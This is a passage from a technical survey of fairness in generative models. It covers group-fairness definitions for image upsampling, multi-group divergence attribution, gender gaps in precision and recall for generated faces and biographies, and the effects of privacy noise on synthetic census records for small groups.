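People also disagree about what the groups are. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) shows that counting South Asians and East Asians as one group rather than two can change whether a program is fair.

Jalal and colleagues study programs that turn a blurry photograph into a sharp one. One such program, PULSE, became notorious for turning a blurry picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. A natural requirement is that the sharpened face belongs to the same group as the original equally often for every group. Jalal and colleagues call this representation demographic parity.

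Suppose 80% of the South Asian faces given to a program come out as South Asian, 10% as East Asian and 10% as white, and the program makes the corresponding errors for East Asians. Its success rate is 80% for each of these two groups but 90% for Asians as a whole, because a South Asian who comes out as East Asian still comes out as Asian. For the program to be fair, its success rate for white people would have to be 80% under the finer grouping and 90% under the broader one, so it can't be fair under both.

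The conflict disappears only if the program never confuses South Asians with East Asians. Jalal and colleagues prove that a program must reconstruct every picture perfectly to meet the requirement for every possible grouping.

EGT avoids the conflict between broad and fine groups if the model matches every fine group's share and each output reveals its group. A broad group's divergence is then the average of its fine groups' divergences, so if all the fine groups have equal divergence, the broad groups do too. But equal divergence across every conceivable group would again require a perfect model. A group that contains only one possible output always has zero divergence, so every other group would need zero divergence too.

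Jalal and colleagues' alternative doesn't require anyone to choose groups. Conditional proportional representation means that, for every group c and every blurry image y,

Pr(sharpened image is in c | y) = Pr(original is in c | y).

If 70% of the people whose photographs would produce a particular blurry image are women, then 70% of a program's reconstructions of that image should be women. Posterior sampling can achieve this by choosing at random among the sharp images that could have produced the blurry one, each with its correct probability. Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method works for every group at once. Because posterior sampling doesn't use group labels, it also protects people who lack the influence to get their group onto a developer's list.

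Jalal and colleagues tested this with a generator trained on 20% cats and 80% dogs. The test used pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs but only 10 dogs into cats. Posterior sampling made similar numbers of errors on the two groups, 70 on cats and 59 on dogs, but this meant it got 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs. They acknowledge that, with two groups, their definition always leaves the minority with the higher error rate.

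They also warn that a program could satisfy their definitions while producing poor images of minorities. This can happen with any fixed list of groups. If the definition held for every possible group, it would rule out poor images, because "badly drawn older women" would itself be a group with the wrong share. But real programs only approximate posterior sampling, and the trained generator they use may have learned little about a minority.

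### Attributing a divergence to overlapping groups

Gopalan and colleagues look for a guarantee that covers a large, possibly infinite, family of groups without requiring a perfect model. The groups can overlap, so a 70-year-old woman is counted among women, people over 60 and women over 60.

Their method, multi-group attribution, compares two distributions using samples from each. They did not apply it to generative models, but an auditor could take P to be the real data and Q the model's output. The auditor then fits a third distribution, W, by giving each output x a weight w(x) that estimates the ratio P(x)/Q(x):

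W(x) = w(x) · Q(x)

If the weights were exact, W would equal P. In practice W is an approximation to P, and the auditor uses it to estimate how far Q is from P within each group. Ideally, every group C in the family would satisfy two conditions:

- W(C) = P(C), so the group has the right share.
- KL(W_C‖Q_C) = KL(P_C‖Q_C), so the estimated divergence within the group is correct.

Several known methods achieve the condition on shares, which Gopalan and colleagues call multiaccuracy, but the condition on divergences requires too many samples. Suppose P and Q each spread their probability evenly over half of all possible outputs, and the auditor must determine whether they use the same half or two halves picked at random. The auditor can't distinguish these cases until some output appears twice. Repeats become likely only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of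 possible outputs, which is about a trillion for records with 80 yes-or-no attributes.

Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the condition on divergences with a weaker one, which they call the Pythagorean property:

KL(P_C‖W_C) + KL(W_C‖Q_C) = KL(P_C‖Q_C)

None of these terms can be negative, so neither term on the left can exceed the one on the right. This has two consequences for every group in the family:

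- Soundness: the divergence that the auditor attributes to the group, KL(W_C‖Q_C), is never higher than the true one.
- Improvement: W is at least as close to the real data as Q is.

For example, suppose half of the real women are athletes, and 70% of those athletes are footballers and 30% are runners. Three quarters of the women the model generates are athletes, split equally between the two sports. If W corrects the proportion of athletes but not the split between sports, the auditor attributes 0.208 bits to women. The distance from W to the real women adds another 0.059 bits, so the true divergence is 0.267 bits.

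Soundness makes a high attributed divergence good evidence of a problem, but a low one does not rule out a problem, because W may have missed most of the error.

### How a partition produces the weights

Gopalan and colleagues get suitable weights from an earlier paper. Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021), in *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights*, argue from standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method can estimate the ratio correctly for every single output. They estimate it for whole regions of outputs instead:

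1. Divide the possible outputs into regions that do not overlap.
2. Within each region, use a learning algorithm to look for a group in the family that makes up a different fraction of the real examples than of the generated ones. If it finds one, refine the regions.
3. When no such group remains, give every output in a region S the weight P(S)/Q(S).

The result is a multicalibrated partition. To sample from W, one picks a region with the probability it has in the real data, then takes a generated example from that region. W is the same as Q if there is only one region, and the same as P if every output has its own region. In the example of the footballers, the regions could be women athletes, women scientists and men.

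The partition gives the Pythagorean property. Each region has the same probability under W and P, and the same fraction of it belongs to group C under both, so the members of C are spread across the regions in the same way. Since w is constant within each region, the average of log w over C is also the same under both distributions. Some algebra shows that this is equivalent to the property.

Correct shares alone are not enough, as Gopalan and colleagues show for three well-known methods that are essentially the same algorithm: log-linear KLIEP, maximum entropy and a divergence estimator by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. Their counterexample has four possible outputs, which we can treat as kinds of biography. The family of groups contains women, men, athletes and scientists.

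| Kind of biography | Real (P) | Generated (Q) | Fitted (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, athlete | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Woman, scientist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Man, athlete | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Man, scientist | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

W gives all four groups the right share, since half of its biographies are about women and three quarters are about scientists. But the generator Q errs only on men, and an auditor using W would also attribute 0.189 bits of divergence to women, when the true figure is zero, so soundness fails. Improvement fails too, because W is 0.208 bits from the real distribution for women, which Q already matches exactly. (The paper gives the same value for both divergences, but KL divergence changes when its arguments are swapped. This doesn't affect the conclusion.)

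### Tests on clusters and handwritten digits

To test the methods, Gopalan and colleagues drew points from 5, 10 or 15 well-separated Gaussian clusters, and from the same clusters moved slightly to one side. The true KL was about 9.02 bits, both overall and within each cluster. They gave each method 30,000 samples and did not retrain it for individual clusters. The table gives each method's overall estimate in bits, with the standard deviation of its estimates across clusters in brackets. KLIEP and uLSIF are older methods that estimate the ratio by regression.

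| Clusters | Multicalibration | Log-linear KLIEP | KLIEP | uLSIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.59 (0.41) | 6.43 (0.42) | 5.41 (0.35) | 6.68 (0.28) |
| 10 | 6.03 (0.57) | 3.64 (2.27) | 5.02 (0.49) | 5.22 (0.51) |
| 15 | 5.92 (0.60) | 2.23 (2.54) | 4.96 (0.92) | 4.39 (0.74) |

Every cluster had the same true divergence, so a perfect method's estimates would have a standard deviation of zero across clusters. With 15 clusters, log-linear KLIEP captured most of the divergence in some clusters but missed it in others, while multicalibration's estimates were much more even. With 5 or 10 clusters, the older methods' estimates were about as even as multicalibration's, or slightly more so. All the estimates were too low. Even with 500,000 samples, multicalibration captured only 7.23 of the 9.02 bits for 15 clusters.

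The advantage was smaller on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one distribution 90% of the digits were odd, and in the other 90% were even, which gives a KL of about 2.5 bits. Using random forests to recognise groups, multicalibration estimated 1.96 bits and log-linear KLIEP estimated 1.93. Using much weaker classifiers, which split the images on a single feature, multicalibration estimated 1.72 and log-linear KLIEP estimated 1.18. KLIEP estimated 0.78 and uLSIF estimated 1.08.

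The researchers also estimated the divergence within pairs of consecutive digits, where it should equal the overall divergence. Multicalibration and log-linear KLIEP both did reasonably well and the older methods did much worse, though all four methods had trouble with 4 and 8. These experiments support the theory, but clusters and digits are far simpler than overlapping groups of people.

### Why small groups remain a problem

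With a finite number of samples, the Pythagorean property can hold only approximately. The allowed error for a group C is β/P(C), where P(C) is the group's share of the population and β is a constant that falls as the number of samples grows. If β is 0.01 bits, the allowed error is 0.02 bits for a group that is half of the population, 0.2 bits for a group of 5% and 1 bit for a group of 1%. The same error is allowed for both soundness and improvement, so the method can still overstate a small group's divergence.

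Samples that include nobody from a group provide no evidence about how closely its generated members resemble its real ones. If a group is missing from 10,000 real and 10,000 generated examples, its share is almost certainly below one in a thousand in both distributions. The error in its share must therefore be tiny, but the divergence within the group could be anything from zero to the maximum.

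### Extensions to image and text generators

Since 2025, researchers have applied checks of many overlapping groups to image generators, mostly to measure each group's share of the images. Jung and colleagues compare generated pictures with a balanced reference set and look for the largest difference across a class of functions, such as short decision trees that split people by gender, age and race. They asked an image generator for pictures of people in various professions. A method for balancing gender reduced the largest difference from 1.18 to 0.27 when they considered only gender, but from 1.89 to 1.32 when they also considered age and race. Training on their own measure reduced these differences to 0.08 and 0.25, respectively.

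In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) search all groups defined by fixing one or more attributes, and report the largest difference in share. The number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for total variation it grows exponentially. The software toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes the method. But the measure uses absolute differences, so if a group with a 1% share disappeared completely, its discrepancy would be only 0.01.

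*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a guarantee for text that covers many tests at once. If a language model's training loss is close enough to the minimum, no recurrent neural network below a certain size can reliably distinguish the model's output from the training text within a window of a given length. The theorem is not about demographic groups, and its guarantee is weak for small groups because detecting errors in a group that appears in only 1% of the text would barely help a network distinguish the output from the training text.

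Ibrahim and colleagues measured image quality within combinations of attributes, using a version of FID based on medical images. Their generator, CompDiff, represents age, sex and race separately and then combines them, so it can use what it learned about elderly patients, Asian patients and women to generate images of elderly Asian women. To test this, they removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time. For each of the 16, CompDiff had a better average score than both a model that received the same attributes in a text prompt and one that adjusted the training loss for each group. However, averaged over all 16 combinations, its advantage over the loss-adjusting model was small enough that chance could explain it.

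In a separate comparison on combinations that remained in the training data, CompDiff did best in all 16 that had at least twenty images. In the rarer combinations, it was unclear which method was better. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* still lists evaluating quality within subgroups as an open statistical question.

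## What experiments on faces and biographies found

Women and men are large enough groups for researchers to compare quality within each one directly, as Vérine and colleagues did for generated faces and biographies. Unlike in their test with altered faces, they did not degrade the outputs, so any gaps come from the models or from the way quality is measured.

### How the researchers set proportions and measured quality

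The faces came from two versions of EDM, a publicly available diffusion model trained on FFHQ photographs. The two versions, VP and VE, differ in how they add and remove noise. The researchers used rejection sampling to set the shares of women and men, once for matched proportions and once for equal proportions.

Four small language models generated the biographies: the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-3.2, and two 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-3, one of them tuned to follow instructions. Each model was prompted to write the summary section of a Wikipedia article about a person of its choice.

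Discarding surplus outputs to equalize the proportions of women and men was impractical for text. Some models wrote about women only 16% of the time, so about four fifths of the men's biographies would have been thrown away. The researchers controlled the proportions only for models whose prompt specified a woman or a man. For the other models, the gaps between women and men are still informative, because precision and recall within a group don't depend on the group's share of the outputs.

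To estimate precision and recall, the researchers used neural networks to turn each face or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They then estimated the regions that the real and the generated examples occupy, ignoring features of their shape that could be due to chance. They published averages over ten random ways of compressing the embeddings. For faces, they used 20,000 generated and 20,000 real images of each gender, so unequal sample sizes can't explain the gaps.

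High precision doesn't mean that a biography is true, or even possible. In one generated text, the Roman statesman Cincinnatus is born in 180 BCE and becomes censor in 247 BCE, 67 years before his birth. Such a text can still be close to real biographies in style and subject matter, which the embeddings mostly reflect.

### The gaps that remained

The table gives the results, in percent, before any training intended to make the models fairer. The faces have matched proportions.

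| Model | Precision, women | Precision, men | Recall, women | Recall, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, EDM-VP | 97.2 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 91.7 |
| Faces, EDM-VE | 98.0 | 95.9 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Biographies, LLaMA 1B | 76.9 | 55.7 | 65.6 | 77.0 |
| Biographies, LLaMA 3B | 78.4 | 53.1 | 72.3 | 87.4 |
| Biographies, Gemma 4B | 87.1 | 66.2 | 84.9 | 97.0 |
| Biographies, Gemma 4B, instruction-tuned | 84.9 | 62.6 | 90.3 | 96.8 |

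All six models have higher precision for women and higher recall for men, so their output about women is more often realistic but covers less of the variety among real women. The gaps are largest for LLaMA 3B, at 25.4 points of precision and 15.1 of recall. Nearly half of its biographies of men fall outside the region of real ones, compared with about a fifth of its biographies of women. But it fails to cover 28% of real biographies of women and only 13% of those of men.

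For faces, Vérine and colleagues report gaps of up to 3.2 points in precision and 7.7 in recall, but their full results include a recall gap of 9.7 points. All three figures come from models they trained to take gender as an input, which was one of the remedies they tried. Without a remedy, the gaps were at most 2.2 points in precision and 4.5 in recall.

Which gender is modelled worse depends on the dataset and the metric. The sum of precision (realism) and recall (variety) is higher for men in the faces and for women in the biographies. But FID, where lower is better, favours women in the faces, at 2.78 against 3.12 for men in EDM-VP. A developer who wants to help the worst-modelled group therefore has to decide whether realism or variety matters more.

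The Gemma models have higher precision and recall than the LLaMA models for both genders, but their precision still differs between genders by more than 20 points.

Across all the experiments, the size of a model's errors in group proportions was almost unrelated to its gaps in quality, with correlations of about 0.1 in magnitude for the recall gap and 0.2 for the FID gap. This fits the theorem that correct proportions don't guarantee equal quality, but it is fairly weak evidence. The calculation pools faces with biographies, and the gaps differ far more between these two kinds of output than between matched and equal proportions. Errors in matched and equal proportions also have a correlation of −1.00 with each other, so they hardly count as separate tests. The faces are more convincing evidence because they had the right proportions and still had gaps. The same was true of biographies from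 models that were told which gender to write about, which had precision gaps of 19 to 24 points.

### Three attempts to narrow the gaps

The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- Conditional training gives the model the gender as an input. For biographies, this means adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for a male or female person.
- Reweighting gives more weight to examples from under-represented groups, as in the method of Choi and colleagues.
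- Min–max training works on whichever group currently has the highest average loss.

For EDM-VP with matched proportions, the results were as follows.

| Training | Precision, women | Precision, men | Recall, women | Recall, men | FID, women | FID, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.2 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Conditional | 98.4 | 96.8 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 3.32 | 3.41 |
| Reweighting | 96.7 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 2.84 | 3.28 |
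| Min–max | 96.7 | 96.8 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

Min–max training almost eliminated the gaps, reducing the combined gap in precision and recall from 2.2 to 0.3. But it closed the recall gap by lowering recall for both genders, by 5.1 points for men and 1.1 points for women, who already had the lower recall. Men's precision improved by 1.6 points, while FID became worse for both genders. Vérine and colleagues describe the fairness gains as a redistribution of errors between groups, but neither group's recall improved in this model.

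Reweighting left a larger gap but raised recall for both genders. Someone who wants the model to cover more of the real variety among women would choose reweighting here, because women's recall was 89.8 with reweighting and 86.4 with min–max.

Min–max training did much better with EDM-VE. With matched proportions, recall rose from 83.4 to 88.4 for women and from 87.8 to 89.5 for men. Precision rose by 1 point for men and fell by 0.8 for women. So min–max training doesn't always narrow the gap by making results worse for the better-off group, even with the same photographs and a closely related model. FID still got worse for both genders, as it did in all four combinations of model and proportions.

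Conditional training nearly eliminated the gap in training loss between women and men in EDM-VP, but the recall gap grew from 4.2 to 6.8 points. A developer who monitored only the losses would have thought the gap in output quality was almost gone too.

For biographies, min–max training slightly narrowed the precision and recall gaps in all four language models. On average, the sum of the two gaps fell from 33.7 points to 30.3. The clearest benefit was in LLaMA 1B, where women's recall rose from 65.6 to 69.4 while men's stayed at 77. The researchers note that fine-tuning language models takes a lot of compute, which limited how far training could change them.

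The paper concludes that min–max is the only one of the three methods that systematically reduces the gaps between genders, but its detailed results show reweighting doing better than this suggests. There are 16 gaps, one in precision and one in recall for each of the four face settings and each of the four language models. The table shows how many gaps each method narrowed and how often it raised the lower-scoring gender's score.

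| Training | Gaps narrowed, out of 16 | Lower score raised, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 9 | 8 |
| Reweighting | 15 | 11 |
| Min–max | 14 | 11 |

Min–max made larger reductions on average, particularly for faces, but was no more consistent than reweighting. Conditional training was clearly less reliable than either.

These counts are only a rough guide. Some of the changes are smaller than a tenth of a point. The ten repetitions varied how the researchers compressed the embeddings, not how they trained the models, so we don't know how much the results would change if they trained the models again. For faces, the baseline is the published model with no further training. No model in the experiments received the same amount of extra training with the ordinary objective, so some of the changes may come from the extra training rather than the fairness methods.

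### Two ways to combine precision and recall

Vérine and colleagues also report a combined gap for each model, but they calculate it differently for faces and biographies. For faces, they add precision and recall within each gender, then take the difference between the two sums. For biographies, they calculate the precision gap and the recall gap separately, then add them.

The calculation used for faces compares the groups' sums of precision and recall, while the one used for biographies adds the separate gaps in precision and recall. The choice matters because women usually have higher precision and men higher recall, so the two gaps partly cancel in the first calculation but not in the second. In the baseline LLaMA 1B, precision and recall add up to 142.4 for women and 132.7 for men, a difference of 9.7. The separate gaps are 21.2 and 11.5, which add up to 32.6.

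Both calculations are possible for every model, because the paper gives the scores for each gender.

| Model | Difference between sums, baseline | Difference between sums, min–max | Separate gaps added, baseline | Separate gaps added, min–max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VP, matched proportions | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces, VP, equal proportions | 2.3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Faces, VE, matched proportions | 2.3 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
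| Faces, VE, equal proportions | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Biographies, LLaMA 1B | 9.7 | 11.8 | 32.6 | 27.3 |
| Biographies, LLaMA 3B | 10.3 | 9.4 | 40.4 | 35.1 |
| Biographies, Gemma 4B | 8.8 | 7.5 | 33.0 | 30.8 |
| Biographies, Gemma 4B, instruction-tuned | 15.8 | 15.4 | 28.8 | 27.9 |

Whichever calculation we use, min–max improves seven of the eight results and makes one worse, but the one that gets worse is different.

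LLaMA 1B is the exception when the gap is measured as the difference between women's and men's sums of precision and recall. Women already had the higher sum, and min–max raised their recall by more than it lowered their precision. The men's sum fell slightly, so the combined gap grew even though the separate gaps in precision and recall both shrank.

When the precision and recall gaps are added, EDM-VE with equal proportions is the exception. Min–max training narrowed neither gap. The baseline had a precision gap of 0.4 points and a recall gap of 2.2. After training, men were 2.0 points ahead in precision and women were 2.3 points ahead in recall. The published figure still fell from 1.8 to 0.3, which looks like a large improvement, because these opposite gaps nearly cancel.

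The difference between sums follows the definition of EGT if one treats precision plus recall as a single measure of quality, as the researchers do. This gives realism and variety equal weight. Adding the separate gaps seems safer for an audit, because more varied biographies of men don't make up for unrealistic ones. Either way, the published combined gaps for faces and biographies can't be compared with each other. The summary on the paper's ICML page repeats that min–max reduces gaps more reliably than existing methods, but gives no new figures.

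### Other evidence from images

Studies of other image generators also find differences between groups, though many measure something other than precision and recall. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) tested programs that sharpen blurry photographs of faces. They measured how often a classifier assigned the sharpened face the same race as the original. They trained the programs on FairFace, a collection of faces labeled by race, and also on a subset of it with the racial imbalance typical of large face datasets.

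None of the programs was statistically fair, even with the better training data, and the imbalanced data made most of them less fair. DDRM, a diffusion method, changed the most. It was the closest to fair when trained on FairFace and the furthest from it when trained on the imbalanced subset. Posterior sampling, the method that Jalal and colleagues recommend, was about equally fair with either training set. The ranking of methods on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another.

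Laszkiewicz and colleagues also show that equal success rates are not enough to keep one group from being overrepresented. Suppose a program preserves the race of half of the people in every group, and whenever it fails for someone outside group 1, it turns them into a member of group 1. If the groups are equally common, group 1 makes up half of the output, no matter how many groups there are.

Results on medical images were more encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared CompDiff with two other generators on chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. CompDiff had the best score in 28 of 29 comparisons, which covered overall quality, quality for individual groups and a version of FID that penalises variation between groups. The exception was eye photographs of Black patients, for which FairDiffusion, which adjusts the training loss for each group, was better by 1.1 FID points.

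CompDiff receives demographic attributes as inputs, so it uses conditional training, which had mixed results for FFHQ faces. How a model uses such inputs may matter more than whether it has them. CompDiff scored better in nearly every group, so its advantage didn't come from making results worse for the better-off groups. But this doesn't establish that the gaps between groups shrank. For combinations of age, sex and race in chest X-rays, the FID that penalises variation was 12.1 for CompDiff and just over 14 for the other two models, but such a score can fall simply because overall quality improves.

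Group shares and variety can also diverge in general-purpose image generators. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave three generators prompts containing places, occupations or surnames whose real racial make-up is known. They compared this make-up with the apparent race of the people in the images, and also measured skin tone and how similar the images were to one another.

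Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most and produced lighter, more uniform skin tones. The racial shares in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's images were furthest from the census data overall, but its skin tones were the most diverse, so an audit that used only one of these measures would rank it either last or first. Neither result shows how realistic or varied the images are within each racial group.

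A good result for gender may not carry over to other attributes. In *INFELM* (2025), an evaluation of text-to-image models, most models matched the gender in the prompt well, with average errors between 0.002 and 0.068, but tended to have high errors for skin tone. DALL-E 3 scored best on gender fairness, yet the skin tones in its images were heavily skewed. The experiments on FFHQ faces cover only gender, so they can't rule out larger gaps by skin tone in the same models.

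### Other evidence from text

Studies of text often compare what a model writes about women with what it writes about men. This can reveal stereotypes, but it doesn't measure the model's divergence from real text for either group. Real biographies of women and men also differ, so a model that wrote identical biographies for both would misrepresent at least one group.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found almost no difference between a language model's essays about men and women when the prompt was neutral. A classifier labelled 61.0% of sentences in the essays about men as agentic, which broadly means presenting the person as active and in control, compared with 59.1% in the essays about women. With a deliberately biased prompt, the figure fell to 28.8% for women and stayed about the same for men, at 63.1%. The small gap under the neutral prompt therefore doesn't show that the model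 treats women and men alike under all instructions.

Ordinary changes of task can also affect the result. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) had Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim women and men. Averaged over all the texts, the four groups differed by at most six percentage points on any measure, and the model almost never refused.

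The averages hid large differences between types of text. When the model continued a story, it used words from a list of stereotypes in 13.5% of the texts about one group and 23% of those about another. In personnel memos, the highest rate for any group was 4%. An auditor who flagged any rate above 5% would flag all four groups in the stories and none in the memos. The 9.5-point gap between the two groups in the stories is larger than any gap in the averages, but some of it may be due to chance, since there were 200 stories per group and four groups to choose from.

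Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that auditors should publish their prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules with their results. Vérine and colleagues generated all their biographies from one basic prompt, so the gaps of around 20 points they found might be larger or smaller with other prompts.

A model can also leave out women when a prompt doesn't specify gender. *Sports and Women's Sports* (2025) asked language models for the results of Olympic events that have both a men's and a women's competition, without specifying which. The models often gave only the men's results, sometimes without labeling them as men's. This is an error in group shares, and an auditor who always specifies gender in the prompt would miss it.

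*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) comes closer to measuring fit, because it compares a language model's log-loss on biographies of women and men within each profession. The loss was 0.43 higher for women among chiropractors and 0.51 higher for men among dietitians. If these were the only two professions and equally common, the differences would mostly cancel, leaving an average difference of 0.04. For architects and composers, the differences were close to zero.

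These differences barely changed over five rounds of training on generated text, so repeated training did not amplify them in this experiment. The largest was among fashion models, where the loss was about 2.04 higher for men. Biographies of male fashion models may simply be harder to predict, so the higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that the language model fits men in this profession worse.

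## What experiments on census records found about the causes

The experiments on faces and biographies found gaps between women and men but could not show what caused them, because nobody can say exactly which distributions a large image or language model can express. Generators for tables are easier to study. Andrey and colleagues judge a generator by what each group loses when synthetic records replace real ones. They chose table generators whose limits they could state in advance and tested them on artificial data with a known distribution, then on American census records.

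### Too simple a model, or too few records

These generators all use a probabilistic graphical model, which is a graph of the columns in a table and the direct links between them. If the graph links schooling to occupation and occupation to income, the generator estimates how common each occupation is at each level of schooling and how common each income is in each occupation. It doesn't measure schooling and income together, so it captures their relationship only to the extent that occupation explains it.

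An approximation error occurs when no graph available to the generator can express the real distribution. If the graph cannot include a link between group and occupation, for example, the generator gives every group the pooled rates, which are closest to those of the largest group. The biography model that used one proportion of athletes for everyone had the same fault, and more data would not help either model.

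Estimation error occurs because the generator learns from a limited number of records. If half of a group works in services, an estimate of that share from 100 people will typically be wrong by about 4 percentage points, and one from 10,000 people by about 0.4. Groups whose members vary more are also harder to estimate.

Some generators choose their graph with a quick search that can miss the best one. Because a large group supplies most of the data, the search may select a graph that fits that group but leaves out links that matter for a smaller group.

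### Experiments with a known distribution

Andrey and colleagues created ten distributions over six yes-or-no attributes, one of which was the group. They then altered each distribution to put group A at a disadvantage in three ways, and drew 40,000 records from every version.

| Setting | Share of group A | Direct influences on one attribute, at most, in A | The same in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2 | 2 |
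| Fewer samples | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Higher complexity | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 10% | 3 | 2 |

They measured the gap as the total variation within A minus that within B. These were the results without privacy noise, or with very little:

- In the base setting, some distributions favoured A and others B. A generator called MST, which can only use graphs shaped like a tree, could not express either group's distribution, but it rarely fitted one much worse than the other.
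- With fewer samples, every generator fitted A worse. The gap was below 0.01 for the most accurate one, PrivBayes, but it always went against A.
- With higher complexity, MST almost always fitted A worse. So did GreedyBayes when each attribute could have at most two direct influences, which is enough to express B but not A.
- With both disadvantages, the gaps for these two limited generators were larger still.

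When group A had both fewer samples and a more complex distribution, there was also a gap that neither a limited model nor a shortage of data fully explains. AIM, a generator that builds its model from small tables of up to three attributes, can express both groups' distributions. It had no consistent gap when A's only disadvantage was complexity, but its gap was larger with both disadvantages than with fewer samples alone. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM chose a graph that suited the majority, group B, but was too simple for A. Their explanation is supported by what happened when they fitted a separate model to each group, so that B's records could not influence A's graph. The gap shrank to about its size with fewer samples alone.

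### One model or four for the census

For a test on data from real people, the researchers used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. The records covered only Black and white people in the five most populous states, with about ten white people for every Black person. The researchers divided them into four groups by race and gender.

Each generator produced 500,000 synthetic records. The researchers compared these with the real records on every pair of attributes and averaged the total variation distance. The table shows the results without privacy noise, multiplied by 100.

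| Generator | Models | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | One for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM | One per group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| GreedyBayes, up to 2 influences | One for everyone | 5.7 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| GreedyBayes, up to 2 influences | One per group | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| GreedyBayes, up to 4 influences | One for everyone | 3.3 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
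| GreedyBayes, up to 4 influences | One per group | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| MST | One for everyone | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST | One per group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

With one model for everyone, every generator fitted Black people at least twice as badly as white people. A shortage of records about Black people can't be the main reason, because a separate AIM model trained only on the shared model's records of Black men reduced the divergence for Black men from 12.0 to 3.0.

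The shared model seems instead to have produced statistics for Black people that were too close to the overall average, as happens when a graph lacks links between race and other attributes. Even when the researchers compared one attribute at a time, the shared AIM model had an average total variation of 6.8 for Black men and 1.4 for white men. Separate models reduced these figures to 0.5 and 0.3.

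Chance could account for much of the gap that remains between separate models. About 23,000 of the synthetic records would describe Black men. Suppose two attributes have ten values each and all 100 combinations are equally common. Even if a generator had exactly the right probabilities, 23,000 records drawn from it would have a total variation of about 2.6 on the scale in the table. With ten times as many records, the figure would be about 0.8.

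Some of the improvement from using four models instead of one may come from measuring more of the data. The researchers let AIM measure up to four small tables per attribute, which allowed 48 tables for the shared model and 40 for each separate model, or 160 in total.

### Why privacy noise weighs more on small groups

Organisations often release synthetic records to avoid exposing real ones, but a generator can memorise and reveal the people it learned from. Differential privacy limits this risk. It requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of possible results O,

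Pr(result from D is in O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(result from D′ is in O) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7.

A common way to meet the requirement is to add random noise to every count. The noise has to hide one person, so its size does not depend on how many people are in the group. With ε = 0.1, a single count is wrong by 10 on average, which is 0.1% for a group of 10,000 people and 10% for a group of 100.

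Researchers studied how privacy noise affects small groups before they examined synthetic records. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced a classifier's accuracy most for groups on which it was already less accurate. That year, Kuppam and colleagues showed that basing funding on noisy statistics could give small districts more than they were due and large ones less.

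Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, extended this work to synthetic data, using records from the 1994 US census and from Texas hospitals. Stronger privacy made PrivBayes produce groups of more equal size, which they call a Robin Hood effect. It made another generator, PATE-GAN, produce groups of less equal size, which they call a Matthew effect. When women made up less than a tenth of the census records, PATE-GAN produced hardly any women at almost every privacy level.

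PrivBayes probably makes group sizes more equal because it replaces negative noisy counts with zero. If a combination of attributes never occurs in the real data and the noise has an average size of 10, the noisy count is negative half of the time and becomes zero. The other half of the time it averages 10, so the combination appears 5 times on average. Common combinations hardly change, so rare ones gain a larger share of the output.

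Ganev and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic data and found that accuracy fell for nearly every group. It usually fell more for the smaller group, whether that group's share of the data had grown or shrunk.

Privacy noise can also affect groups of equal size. In the artificial data with higher complexity, AIM fitted group A worse at ε = 1, but not when no noise was added. Andrey and colleagues think the noise disrupted the choice of graph, which matters more for a group with a complex distribution. PrivBayes did not have this problem.

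In the census data, a model trained with noise sometimes fit better than one trained without it. For Black men, the shared AIM model had a divergence of 8.2 at ε = 10 and 12.0 without noise. The noise-free version is the researchers' own adaptation, which can express the same distributions but chooses its tables differently, so nearly a third of its error for Black men could have been avoided without a richer model or more data.

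### Separate models under strong privacy

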